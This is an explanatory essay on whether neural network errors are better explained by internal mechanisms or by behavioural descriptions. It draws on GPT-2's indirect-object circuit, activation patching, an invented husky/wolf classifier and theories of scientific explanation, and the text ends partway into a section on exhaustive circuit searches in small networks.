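# Explaining neural network errors: internal mechanisms and behavioural descriptions

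## What counts as an error, and three meanings of direction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the rules by which the trained network turns an input into an output, so when it gives a wrong answer, there is usually no faulty line of code to blame. People who study the failure have to explain or describe it in some other way.

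Explanations of a neural network's errors are broadly of two kinds. A behavioural description states when and how the network errs, in terms of its inputs and outputs alone. A mechanistic account states which internal parts produced the output and how they worked together to do so. The field that looks for such accounts is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of that field, draws the same boundary. It describes behavioural work as treating the model as a black box and studying pairs of inputs and outputs, and mechanistic work as examining the computation in between.

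Researchers disagree about whether internal mechanisms or behavioural descriptions explain an error, and about which to study first. They disagree partly because the phrase "from behaviour to mechanism" can refer to the order of causes, the order in which the research was done, or which of the two explains the other. A claim that is true in one of these senses can easily be false in another.

### Inside a language model

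A program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by *d*, the model gives it *e*^*d* times the probability.

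Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds two sorts of part. Attention heads move information between positions: at a given position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and brings over a mix of their contents in those proportions. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") transform the vector at each position separately. Both sorts of part add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the step for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

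$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final vector is therefore the original input vector plus everything the model's parts have added to it, and the model computes its logits from the final vector at the last position. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can ask how much a single head contributed to the difference between two words' logits. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in total.

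A network's activations at an internal point are the numbers it computes there for a given input. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss how odd this makes the subject. Researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly and change any internal value, yet they still understand the system as a whole poorly. They can list every multiplication behind any wrong answer, but the list explains little about the error.

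### Errors need a standard

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made this task, called indirect object identification, a standard test case. Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of them, the subject, as the giver; the task is to continue with the other, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the recipient's name about 35 times as probable as the giver's.

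Suppose that on the sentence above the model outputs John instead. What makes this an error? Nothing in the arithmetic does. An error is a relation between an output and a standard, and people supply the standard. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, spell out its ingredients. A task comes with a distribution of prompts *x*, a rule *y*(*x*) that fixes the correct answer to each, and a set of candidate answers, which for the indirect-object task contains just the two names. The model's choice ŷ(*x*) is the candidate with the highest logit. The errors of the model are then the set

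$$\mathcal{E} = \{x : \hat{y}(x) \neq y(x)\}.$$

In their own sample of 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small made 884 errors by this definition.

Changing any ingredient changes which outputs count as errors, even though the weights stay the same. Under the rule "continue with the giver's name", the 884 errors become correct answers and the other 99,116 prompts become errors. The candidate set also matters. Wang and colleagues found that the right name received on average only 49% of the probability, so about half went to other tokens. Requiring the right name to beat every other token in the vocabulary, not only the other name, can never produce fewer errors than the two-name standard and may well produce more.

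The definition of an error also imposes a threshold that isn't present in the computation. Zhang and colleagues define the margin as the logit of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, and a negative margin is an error. The network may process a prompt with a margin of +0.1 and one with a margin of −0.1 almost identically, but only the second counts as an error.

So nothing in the weights marks an output as an error. A head that copies names will copy Mary on one prompt and John on the next, with the same weights. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the right name's logit even on the kind of sentence the model nearly always completes correctly, so some push towards the wrong name is normal when the model gets the answer right. When Zhang and colleagues traced some of GPT-2 small's wrong names, they found that heads that normally help produce the right name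 had copied the wrong one because the signals reaching them had changed. "The mechanism of the error" can therefore be a working part that does what it always does, on an input where this leads to the wrong name.

### Two accounts of one wrong answer

The narrowest behavioural description of the supposed error is that the model ranks John above Mary on this sentence. This is true but nearly useless, because it covers only one case. Wang and colleagues give a good description that covers many. Between the trip to the store and John giving away some milk, they inserted a sentence that names the recipient a second time, such as "Mary had a good day". This raised the share of wrong names from 0.7% to 23.4%. The extra length did not cause the rise, since the share was 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated the giver's name instead.

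This description uses only inputs and outputs, but the comparison still supports the causal claim that naming the recipient twice raises the chance of a wrong answer. Behavioural evidence can establish causes as well as correlations, because an experimenter can intervene on an input just as well as on an activation. The description doesn't show what happens between the input and the logits, or explain why the model still answers correctly on about three in four of these sentences.

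A mechanistic account, by contrast, should identify particular components or features, show how they fit together into a larger computation, predict new cases and survive interventions, according to Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*. An account of the supposed error might run as follows, with invented details that resemble the circuit Wang and colleagues published for this task. At the second "John", an early head detects that the name has occurred before. A later head carries that signal to the end of the sentence, where it normally reduces the weight that a name-copying head puts on John. In this sentence, the word "drink" alters what the later head picks up, so the signal arrives weak. The name-copying head then puts more weight on John than on Mary, and John gets the higher logit.

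Researchers call a set of parts and connections like this a circuit, meaning the portion of the network's computation graph that they propose produces a given behaviour. Every step in the explanation could be false, and looking at activations is a poor way to check it. For example, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from activations. If a probe can tell from the activations at the last position which name has occurred twice, those activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

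The bluntest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output with an uninformative value and observes what changes. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set outputs to zero. Zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the average output of earlier ones. They instead replaced outputs with their average over similar sentences that contain three different names. This removes information about which name was repeated but preserves the fact that a name appeared in that position.

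Activation patching is more delicate. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies one internal value from the run on the first into the run on the second, and observes the output. For the supposed error, the donor could be the same sentence with "snack" in place of "drink", if the model gets that one right. Let *m* be Mary's logit minus John's, and let it be +2 in the donor run and −1 in the run with the error. Now copy the later head's output across, and say *m* rises to +1.4. Zhao gives a normalised score for this,

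$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{error}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{error}}} = \frac{1.4 - (-1)}{2 - (-1)} = 0.8,$$

which would mean that this one value restores most of the difference between the right answer and the wrong one. A score near 0 would mean that it hardly matters, and scores below 0 or above 1 can occur as well. Zhao warns against reading too much into either result. A successful patch does not show that the value is the only cause. A failed patch does not show that the value is irrelevant, because the copied value may not fit its new surroundings, or because another part of the network may do the same job.

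Finally, steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. If adding a "this name has occurred before" direction changed the output from John back to Mary, that would support the account, but it would also fix the error whether or not the account was right about where the signal was lost.

### Causation, inquiry and explanation

Causation in a network has one direction. The input fixes the first activations, these fix the next, and the last ones fix the output. On a single pass through the network the word John, once it has come out, changes nothing further down. (When the model goes on to generate more text, John becomes part of the next input, and the same direction holds again.)

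Researchers can investigate a computation in any order. Wang and colleagues found it easiest to start at the logits and work backwards, asking at each stage which heads fed the ones they had already identified. The algorithm they found runs forwards. It finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Researchers could also investigate the supposed error backwards. They would start with John's lead in the logits and find the head that added most to it. Then they would ask why this head put so much weight on John and what weakened the signal that should have prevented it, and finally trace the cause to the word "drink". Their written explanation would follow the reverse order, from "drink" to John's lead.

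An inquiry can also begin with the model's internals, which is how Wang and colleagues arrived at the sentences that name the recipient twice. They already believed that the model tells the giver from the recipient by detecting repeated names, so they predicted that repeating the recipient's name would make the model do worse, and it did. Starting from the mechanism led them to a behavioural description, so where an inquiry starts doesn't settle what kind of statement it ends with. They conceded that the sentences are simple enough for someone to have found them without the circuit, given enough effort, and they did not fully understand the mechanisms at work in them.

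To explain something is to cite some facts to account for others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow a long tradition in the philosophy of science and treat an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. Some "why" questions are about causes, and others are about grounds for belief. We answer "Why did the model output John?" by citing what brought the output about, which may include a weak signal, a head and a word in the prompt. We answer "Why do you believe that this head copied John?" by citing what the model produced when someone ablated or patched the head. This behaviour is evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't explain the mechanism.

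Research can start from outputs even though internals produce them, just as a detective can start from the body to find out what killed the victim. Assuming that research must start with internals is the opposite mistake, and it is just as common. The order in which the research was done also doesn't settle whether an explanation has to cite causes, or why citing an effect to explain its cause seems so empty. Those questions have their own philosophical literature.

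### One wrong answer or a class of them

"Why does the model get this wrong?" is also ambiguous about which errors it covers. It may refer to the one sentence about Mary and the drink, to sentences in which the recipient's name occurs twice, or to all 884 errors.

Mechanistic and behavioural explanations can each cover one case or many, although *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) tends to assign single decisions to methods that look at a model's outputs from outside, and general classes of problems to mechanistic work. Barez and colleagues describe two lines of mechanistic research on circuits. One looks for the smallest set of components that suffices for a capability, which researchers define by a dataset of prompts; a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The other traces the interactions that led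 to the model's output on one particular prompt. Behavioural statements can also describe one case or many, as the two about Mary and John show. An argument for mechanistic accounts of general capabilities therefore does not by itself support mechanistic accounts of a given mistake.

Generalising from one error to its class is risky, because people group errors by outward behaviour. Zhang and colleagues traced two errors in which GPT-2 small named the giver instead of the recipient. In one, it chose Courtney instead of Sara because information from elsewhere in the sentence changed how the attention heads selected among the names. In the other, it chose Vanessa instead of Katie because its early processing of the correct name made later heads retrieve that name less well. The two errors are the same by the behavioural standard, but repairing the cause of the first might not help with the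 second.

A class of successes is no safer as a guide. Even a good account of how the model finds the recipient on 99% of sentences may not explain the rest, and a circuit that researchers selected because it performs the task well may perform it better than the model does. Zhao points out that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, so researchers who want to explain errors have to specify which errors they mean.

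### Plausible and faithful

Another explanation of the supposed error is that the model output John because John was the last person mentioned. Most readers would accept this because it is short and describes a slip a tired person might make, but neither reason shows that anything in the network corresponds to it.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on how to evaluate explanations of language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that misstates how the model reached it.

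They also use an imaginary system to show how badly user studies can mislead. The system highlights supposedly important parts of the input, but it picks random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with the computation. Users would still make better decisions with them, because they could recognise a wrong answer by its odd-looking explanation. Showing that an explanation helps people catch errors is therefore valuable, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful.

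Faithfulness comes in two kinds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define behavioural faithfulness as the explanation giving the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness as the intermediate steps matching too. For the second kind, when the explanation is run as an algorithm on inputs from a stated distribution, its value at each stage should be close to the model's activations at the corresponding layer. The rule "output the name that occurs only once" is behaviourally faithful on almost all the indirect-object sentences, but fails on exactly those where the model makes an error. A table that lists each sentence beside the model's answer, including John, is perfectly faithful in behaviour but explains nothing.

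Barez and colleagues point out that two models with the same inputs and outputs may carry out very different computations, so matching a model's outputs doesn't show that an explanation describes how the model produced them. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg found that one family of published faithfulness tests assumes that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Such a test can rule out an explanation whose outputs differ from the model's, but matching outputs don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful it is, and for which model, task and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

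Plausibility and faithfulness may still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation, in a small sample, between how plausible OpenAI's GPT-4o judged language models' explanations of their own answers to be and a faithfulness score based on activation patching. Even a well-established correlation would be less reassuring for errors than for correct answers. The plausibility scores used reference explanations, which explain the right answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg object to any faithfulness test that relies on human-provided answers, because these bring in what people think the model *should* do. What the model should do and what it did at least agree about the name when it correctly outputs Mary, but not when it outputs John. In that case, an explanation that sounds sensible to someone who knows the answer is Mary may describe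 a computation that never took place.

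## Philosophical arguments about what makes an account explanatory

An account of an error can be true without explaining the error. Philosophers of science illustrate the difference with bird guidebooks, which may describe a species accurately without explaining how it develops or behaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, theorists of explanation mostly accept that explaining differs from merely describing, but they disagree about what the difference is. Their disagreement matters here because a statement of when a network errs may likewise describe the errors without explaining them.

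### Deductions that run both ways

Carl Hempel gave the most influential twentieth-century answer, starting with a 1948 paper he wrote with Paul Oppenheim. On his deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), we explain something by deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, an astronomer can explain the position of Mars by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's earlier position and velocity. If all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, we can also deduce that a particular member is bald, but this doesn't explain his baldness, because the generalisation is true only by accident. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to tell laws from accidents. He thought a good explanation makes us understand an event by showing that we should have expected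 it.

The trouble is that some deductions work just as well backwards. Woodward (1984), in *Explanatory Asymmetries*, traces the classic case to Sylvain Bromberger, who in 1966 used the example of a pendulum. The time *T* that a pendulum takes to swing there and back depends on its length *L* and on the strength of gravity *g*:

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{gT^2}{4\pi^2}.$$

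A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth, and its length explains why. We can also use the law relating the two to deduce the length from the time, but nobody thinks the time explains the length. The same is true of a flagpole and its shadow. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, and although we can work out the height from the shadow, the shadow doesn't explain it.

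Wesley Salmon found that a valid deduction can also fail to explain because it relies on an irrelevant fact. In his example, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The deduction is valid, but the pills made no difference to the outcome. Salmon's diagnosis of all these cases is that an explanation has to cite what brought the outcome about, and a shadow doesn't bring about the height of a flagpole.

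Woodward suggests that explanation does not always run in one direction, so these examples may not establish a universal rule. This does not affect the case of a trained network, because its computation runs only from input to output.

Neural networks easily meet Hempel's requirements for explanation, although it is debatable whether a list of weights counts as a law of nature. Anyone who has the weights and the input can deduce any of the network's outputs with certainty. If deduction were enough, we would already have an explanation of every error.

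### A husky in the snow

Consider an invented classifier for photographs of wolves and huskies. It measures the length of the animal's snout and the amount of snow in the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 3. It answers "wolf" when

$$2\cdot\text{snout} + 3\cdot\text{snow} - 4 > 0$$

and "husky" otherwise. One photograph shows a husky with a snout of 0 and snow of 2. The score is 0 + 6 − 4 = +2, so the classifier answers "wolf". The weights and the input explain this error: the snout contributed nothing, the snow contributed 6, and subtracting 4 wasn't enough to cancel it.

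Suppose someone knows the input, the −4 and the wrong answer, but not the weights. The answer was "wolf", so 2*w* − 4 must be above 0, where *w* is the snow weight. This means *w* must be above 2, but it could be 2.1 or 50. They can't infer anything about the snout weight from the error, because the classifier multiplied it by zero.

An error can be conclusive evidence about a mechanism without explaining it. The error alone doesn't determine the weight, but suppose the same person also sees the score of +2. Then 2*w* − 4 = 2, so *w* is exactly 3. This deduction is as exact as the pendulum's, but it still doesn't explain why the weight is 3, because the weight was already 3 before anyone showed the classifier this husky. Earlier errors did help to set the weight during training, but an explanation that cites training cites those errors and not this one.

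### Interventions

Woodward later developed a theory that accounts for this asymmetry. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), another entry in the same encyclopedia, summarises it. On this theory, "C causes E" is true if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of E's possible values. An intervention is an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C. A good explanation therefore entails what happened and also answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

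Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but tilting the ground to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the pole. Jones would not get pregnant without the pills either. In the classifier, lowering the snow weight from 3 to 1 changes the husky's score to −2 and corrects the answer, while crossing out "wolf" and writing "husky" leaves the weight at 3.

Causal claims also differ in how widely they hold. A spring's force grows in proportion to how far we stretch it, until we stretch it so far that it breaks. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant over the range of interventions under which it holds. So a claim about a network's errors can be causal even if it holds under only a narrow range of interventions.

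Now take a second network that uses brightness where the classifier uses snow:

$$2\cdot\text{snout} + 3\cdot\text{brightness} - 4 > 0.$$

Suppose that in every photograph anyone has collected, the brightness equals the amount of snow. The two networks then make exactly the same errors. They come apart only when someone changes brightness and snow separately, as in these photographs of a husky with a snout of 0:

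| Scene | Snow | Brightness | Snow network | Brightness network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in sunshine | 2 | 2 | +2, "wolf" | +2, "wolf" |
| Snow at dusk | 2 | 0 | +2, "wolf" | −4, "husky" |
| Pale sand in sunshine | 0 | 2 | −4, "husky" | +2, "wolf" |
| Dark grass | 0 | 0 | −4, "husky" | −4, "husky" |

Darkening the picture while keeping the snow would distinguish the networks. Pasting a sunlit snowy background behind the husky would not, because it changes the brightness along with the snow and so isn't an intervention on snow by Woodward's definition.

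No amount of counting errors in the original collection could do this. Salmon tried for a time to define explanatory relevance in terms of probability. On his definition, a property is relevant to an outcome if the outcome's probability is different with the property than without it. Snow and brightness both meet this definition for both networks. More generally, statistical dependence alone is not enough to identify causes. The pattern of dependence can be the same when A causes B and B causes C as when B causes both A and C.

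The experimenter can tell the two networks apart using four photographs, without examining their internal mechanisms. So the need to find causes is not by itself an argument for examining those mechanisms.

### Parts and their organisation

In 2000, Machamer, Darden and Craver published one of the founding papers of a philosophical movement known as the new mechanists. New mechanists hold that we explain a phenomenon by showing which parts of a system produce it, what each part does and how the parts work together. They don't think a causal link between input and output is enough. For example, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without describing the mechanism by which it works.

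A third network shows why this might matter. It has two identical snow detectors and uses whichever gives the larger value. It gives the same answer as the original classifier on every photograph, so no test on inputs can distinguish them. But if an engineer ablates the original's only snow detector by setting it to 0, the husky's score falls to −4 and the classifier gets the right answer. Ablating one of the two detectors in the third network leaves the score at +2, and the husky is still classified as a "wolf". Anyone who wants to repair one of these networks by changing its parts therefore needs to know which network it is.

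Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation must contain. Craver sets a high standard. He counts Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of how nerve cells fire as a mere "mechanism sketch" because it gave channels in the cell membrane a role but did not specify how molecules open and close them. His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm.

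The critics have the stronger argument about networks, because the complete computation behind an output is useless as an explanation. Holtzman and Tan also argue this in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025). The philosopher Michael Strevens offers a way to choose what to keep. He starts with premises describing all the causal influences on an event, then removes or weakens them as far as he can while those that remain still entail that the event occurs. An explanation of why a window broke needs to mention the rock that hit it, but not the path of each splinter.

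In the husky example, we can ignore the snout weight because the snout input was 0. We can also weaken "the snow weight is 3" to "the snow weight is more than 2", which is exactly what we could deduce about the weights from the error. So the same fact explains the error when we reason forwards and is inferred from the error when we reason backwards. Only the forward argument is an explanation, and the amount of information in each argument can't account for that difference.

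Kaplan and Craver draw a related contrast between mechanistic models and merely descriptive, or "phenomenal", ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this contrast, descriptive models are those that aren't meant to capture a system's causal structure. A behavioural description can still capture some of that structure. The experimenter who darkened the snow captured the causal link between the contents of a photograph and the answer, but left out the steps in between. The resulting description is more than a list of what happened, though it is incomplete as an account of the mechanism.

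### Does "it errs on snowy photographs" explain an error?

A tester who has never opened the original classifier could accurately report that it mistakes huskies for wolves when there is enough snow, which for a snout of 0 means more than 4/3 on the scale. It would be false to report simply that the classifier errs on snowy photographs, because it correctly classifies wolves in deep snow. It also makes errors without snow. For example, a wolf with a snout of 1 on bare ground scores −2 and is classified as a husky. The formula covers both kinds of error, though they look different to someone who sees only the inputs and outputs.

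There is a good case that the corrected statement explains why the network classified the husky as a wolf, provided that the statement survives interventions. If the tester adds and removes snow while holding brightness and snout fixed, and the answer changes each time the amount of snow crosses the threshold, we know what made the difference in this photograph and what the answer would have been on grass. Holtzman and Tan defend experiments on prompts as causal interventions for the same reason. Strevens's theory also allows such explanations, because it lets an explanation treat part of a system as a black box and take its behaviour for granted, although he thinks that opening the box would deepen the explanation.

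The argument against counting a behavioural description as an explanation is that it only repeats what needs explaining. Suppose a tester looks at a classifier's errors on huskies, notices snow in the images, and names the group "snowy huskies". If we ask why the classifier gets one of these images wrong and are told that it gets snowy huskies wrong, we learn only that it makes the same error on similar images.

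Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, run into an extreme version of this problem in their definition of behaviour. They treat a behaviour as a function *B* that takes an input to a model *M* and predicts some feature of the output. They measure how much it explains by how many bits of information it gives about what the model will do. For a model without randomness, the most explanatory behaviour is then a copy of the model. They call this behaviour "degenerate", since it predicts every output and brings us no closer to explaining any of them. Their remedy is to charge for length as well, and to look for the behaviour that minimises

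$$|C(B)| + \alpha\, H(M \mid B).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the behaviour. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the model's output once we know what the behaviour predicts, and α sets the penalty for this uncertainty.

Suppose the classifier gets 200 of 1,000 husky photographs wrong, and α is set to 1,000 so that every photograph counts. With no description, the remaining uncertainty is about 722 bits. A table of the errors removes that uncertainty but takes about 722 bits to write, so the total stays the same. If a rule about snow takes 100 bits to write and predicts every answer, the total falls to 100 bits.

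This partly answers the charge of repetition. The rule is much shorter than the list it replaces, and it makes predictions about photographs that nobody has taken yet. But a rule about brightness would fit the original collection equally well, and a short rule can also deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow, even though the shadow doesn't explain the height. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, and they recognise the same limit, since a zip file is shorter than the original but may not help anyone understand its contents. The tester can show that there is a pattern by finding a short rule, but has to intervene to show that the pattern is causal.

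I think the objection holds for the general pattern of errors but not for this particular husky. "It mistakes huskies for wolves when there is enough snow" can't explain why the classifier makes mistakes of this kind, because it only states that the classifier makes them. To explain the pattern, we have to cite the snow weight and the −4. But the statement can explain why the classifier labelled this husky a wolf, because it identifies the feature of the photograph that the answer depended on.

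Most descriptions of real models are less tidy. In the indirect-object task, naming the recipient twice raised the share of wrong names to 23.4%. Hempel required a statistical explanation to make the outcome highly probable, so by his standard this doesn't explain any single wrong name. Salmon dropped that requirement and accepted the strange consequence that the same facts explain both the wrong names and the right ones. He defended this for truly random processes, where nothing further separates one outcome from the other. But the network's scores don't come from a random process, so some difference between the sentences always separates those that lead to an error from those that don't. Until someone finds that difference, the description explains why errors are more common when the recipient is named twice, but not why the model made an error on one such sentence and not on another.

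### Why this answer and not another

Philosophers call an explanation contrastive when it answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" People naturally ask such questions about errors, because someone who calls an answer wrong already has another one in mind.

The choice of alternative can change the explanation completely. The classifier could have a third possible answer, "arctic fox", and choose the answer with the highest score. "Husky" would always score 0, "wolf" would score the same as before, and "arctic fox" would score 3·snow + 2·coat − 5, where "coat" measures how white the fur is. Our husky is grey, with a coat of 0, so the scores would be 0 for "husky", +2 for "wolf" and +1 for "arctic fox".

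Someone who says that "the snow explains the error" is assuming, without saying so, that the question is why the classifier answered "wolf" rather than "husky". The snow does explain that, because "wolf" would have scored −4 without it. But it doesn't explain why the classifier answered "wolf" rather than "arctic fox", because it adds 6 to both scores. Without the snow, "wolf" would still be one point ahead, at −4 against −5. Since the snout and coat are both 0, that lead comes from the constants in the two scores.

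Contributions also cancel in language models. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally may help explain why the model produced a name rather than "the", but not why it produced "John" rather than "Mary". Measuring the difference between the two logits tests that contrast directly. Activation patching also tests a contrast, because the donor run supplies the alternative. Using a different donor may therefore identify a different part of the network.

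Contrastive explanations don't have to mention internal parts. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe counterfactual explanations, a family of methods that work out how an input would have to change for the network to give a particular output. For the husky and the original two answers, reducing the snow from 2 to 4/3 is just enough. Davies and Khakzar class these methods as behavioural and compare them to the school of psychology that studied people only through stimulus and response.

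### What looking inside adds

The strongest reason to study a network's internal mechanisms is that a behavioural explanation describes a pattern in the network's behaviour without explaining what causes it. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook give a real example similar to the husky. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook argue that highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the apple. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

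Sticking a label on an apple is an intervention on the input, so it already shows what caused the wrong answer. Studying the neurons helps explain why the network treats writing as evidence about an object at all. Kästner and Crook would probably accept this division, since they agree that other methods can explain particular instances of a system's behaviour. Their main argument concerns whole systems. They want to know how the parts of an airport weapons scanner work together so that they can anticipate failures on untested inputs, because nobody can test the scanner on every possible input.

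They cite Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, as proof that this is possible. Olah and colleagues found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters that detects curves, and described its algorithm in a few sentences. One of them then followed that description to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is an impressive test of a mechanistic account, but it concerns something the network does well, so it leaves open how far such accounts can explain the network's errors.

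Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and claim that a trained network already contains the explanation of its behaviour in its internal computations, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. Explanatory faithfulness can then be judged against those computations. An account with one snow detector matches every output of the network with two, but it does not match the steps in between. They also require a mechanistic explanation to trace the causes without gaps, which "it mistakes huskies for wolves when there is enough snow" does not do. But this requirement defines a field of research rather than explanation in general, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi still call statistical explanations "explanations" when they contrast them with mechanistic ones.

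One of their conditions, that an activation represents a property only if it can also misrepresent it, is especially useful for explaining errors. Suppose the classifier's snow detector reads 2 for a husky on a white carpet. The detector has misrepresented the scene. If the husky is in real snow, the detector is accurate, and the error comes from the weight the classifier gives to snow. The classifier answers "wolf" in both cases, but correcting the first error requires a better detector, while correcting the second requires a different weight.

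Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and the best choice depends on what they want to know. Similarly, one breakdown of a network may be useful for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. If they are right, anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful has to specify which breakdown they mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with them about whether there is a single correct breakdown, though they accept that the best explanation depends on the purposes of the person asking. The question is partly empirical, since researchers can check in very small networks whether several incompatible explanations pass the same tests.

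### Where to begin

Williams and colleagues call the dichotomy between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". Researchers who ablate or patch a component have to look at the outputs to learn what it did. Behavioural studies can show which phenomena need a mechanism to explain them, and odd failures in edge cases can reveal which algorithm a network is probably using. Williams and colleagues quote the philosopher William Bechtel, who wrote that one has to look "down, around and up" to find a mechanism: down at the parts, around at how they are organised, and up at the setting the whole system works in.

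Holtzman and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should ask what models do before asking why. They imagine that a laboratory releases the "Newformer", a model that outperforms every transformer but has a completely different architecture. Methods that rely on attention heads would be useless on it, but researchers could immediately test whether it repeats itself or copies from its input as the old models did. They also note that researchers first noticed transformers copying text from their input, then found the heads responsible, and from there discovered "induction heads", which continue more abstract patterns. By contrast, researchers who found that the vectors inside language models cluster in certain directions took this for a defect and tried to fix it, although later work suggested that it may do no harm and may even help.

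These are good reasons to study behaviour first, but they don't show that behaviour should come first in an explanation. Holtzman and Tan claim that work on internals has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had, though the prediction Wang and colleagues made from their circuit was an exception. Holtzman and Tan call the two approaches complementary, as do Davies and Khakzar, who are much keener on studying internals.

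### Whether large networks have mechanisms worth finding

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the mechanistic programme altogether in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, less than a kilobyte. They say that compressing the weights into a paragraph loses the edge cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often where the risks lie.

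They also point to the field's record. In one study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in a single task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, the components did worse, which suggests that these components were only part of the explanation.

Williams and colleagues reply in a footnote that mechanistic work need not be reductionist. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one mechanism, then explain the firing by a further mechanism of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic or more real than the other. Kästner and Crook also deny that explaining a model requires going all the way down to its parameters, and note that the same patterns may recur many times within the model.

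This is an effective reply to the comparison with molecules, and the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend is consistent with it. They favour "representation engineering", which studies and alters patterns of activity spread across many neurons. This approach describes the network at a higher level, but it still describes the inside, so their essay gives little support for explaining errors from inputs and outputs alone. Their point about edge cases also applies to behavioural descriptions, since these too must be short enough to read.

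The reply that mechanisms exist at many levels is less effective against their other complaints. It doesn't show that researchers can find a mechanism at a useful level in a large model, or that the mechanism will still account for the model's behaviour when the task changes slightly.

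## Exhaustive searches in very small networks

Large models contain too many candidate mechanisms to test them all, so researchers who find one usually can't tell whether a different one would have passed the same tests. In a network with six hidden neurons, they can test every circuit. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks that compute simple logical functions. For one network, they found more than 45,000 explanations that passed their tests perfectly, most of them incompatible with one another.

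### Finding the place first or the algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding a mechanism. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and then search the activations for its intermediate steps.

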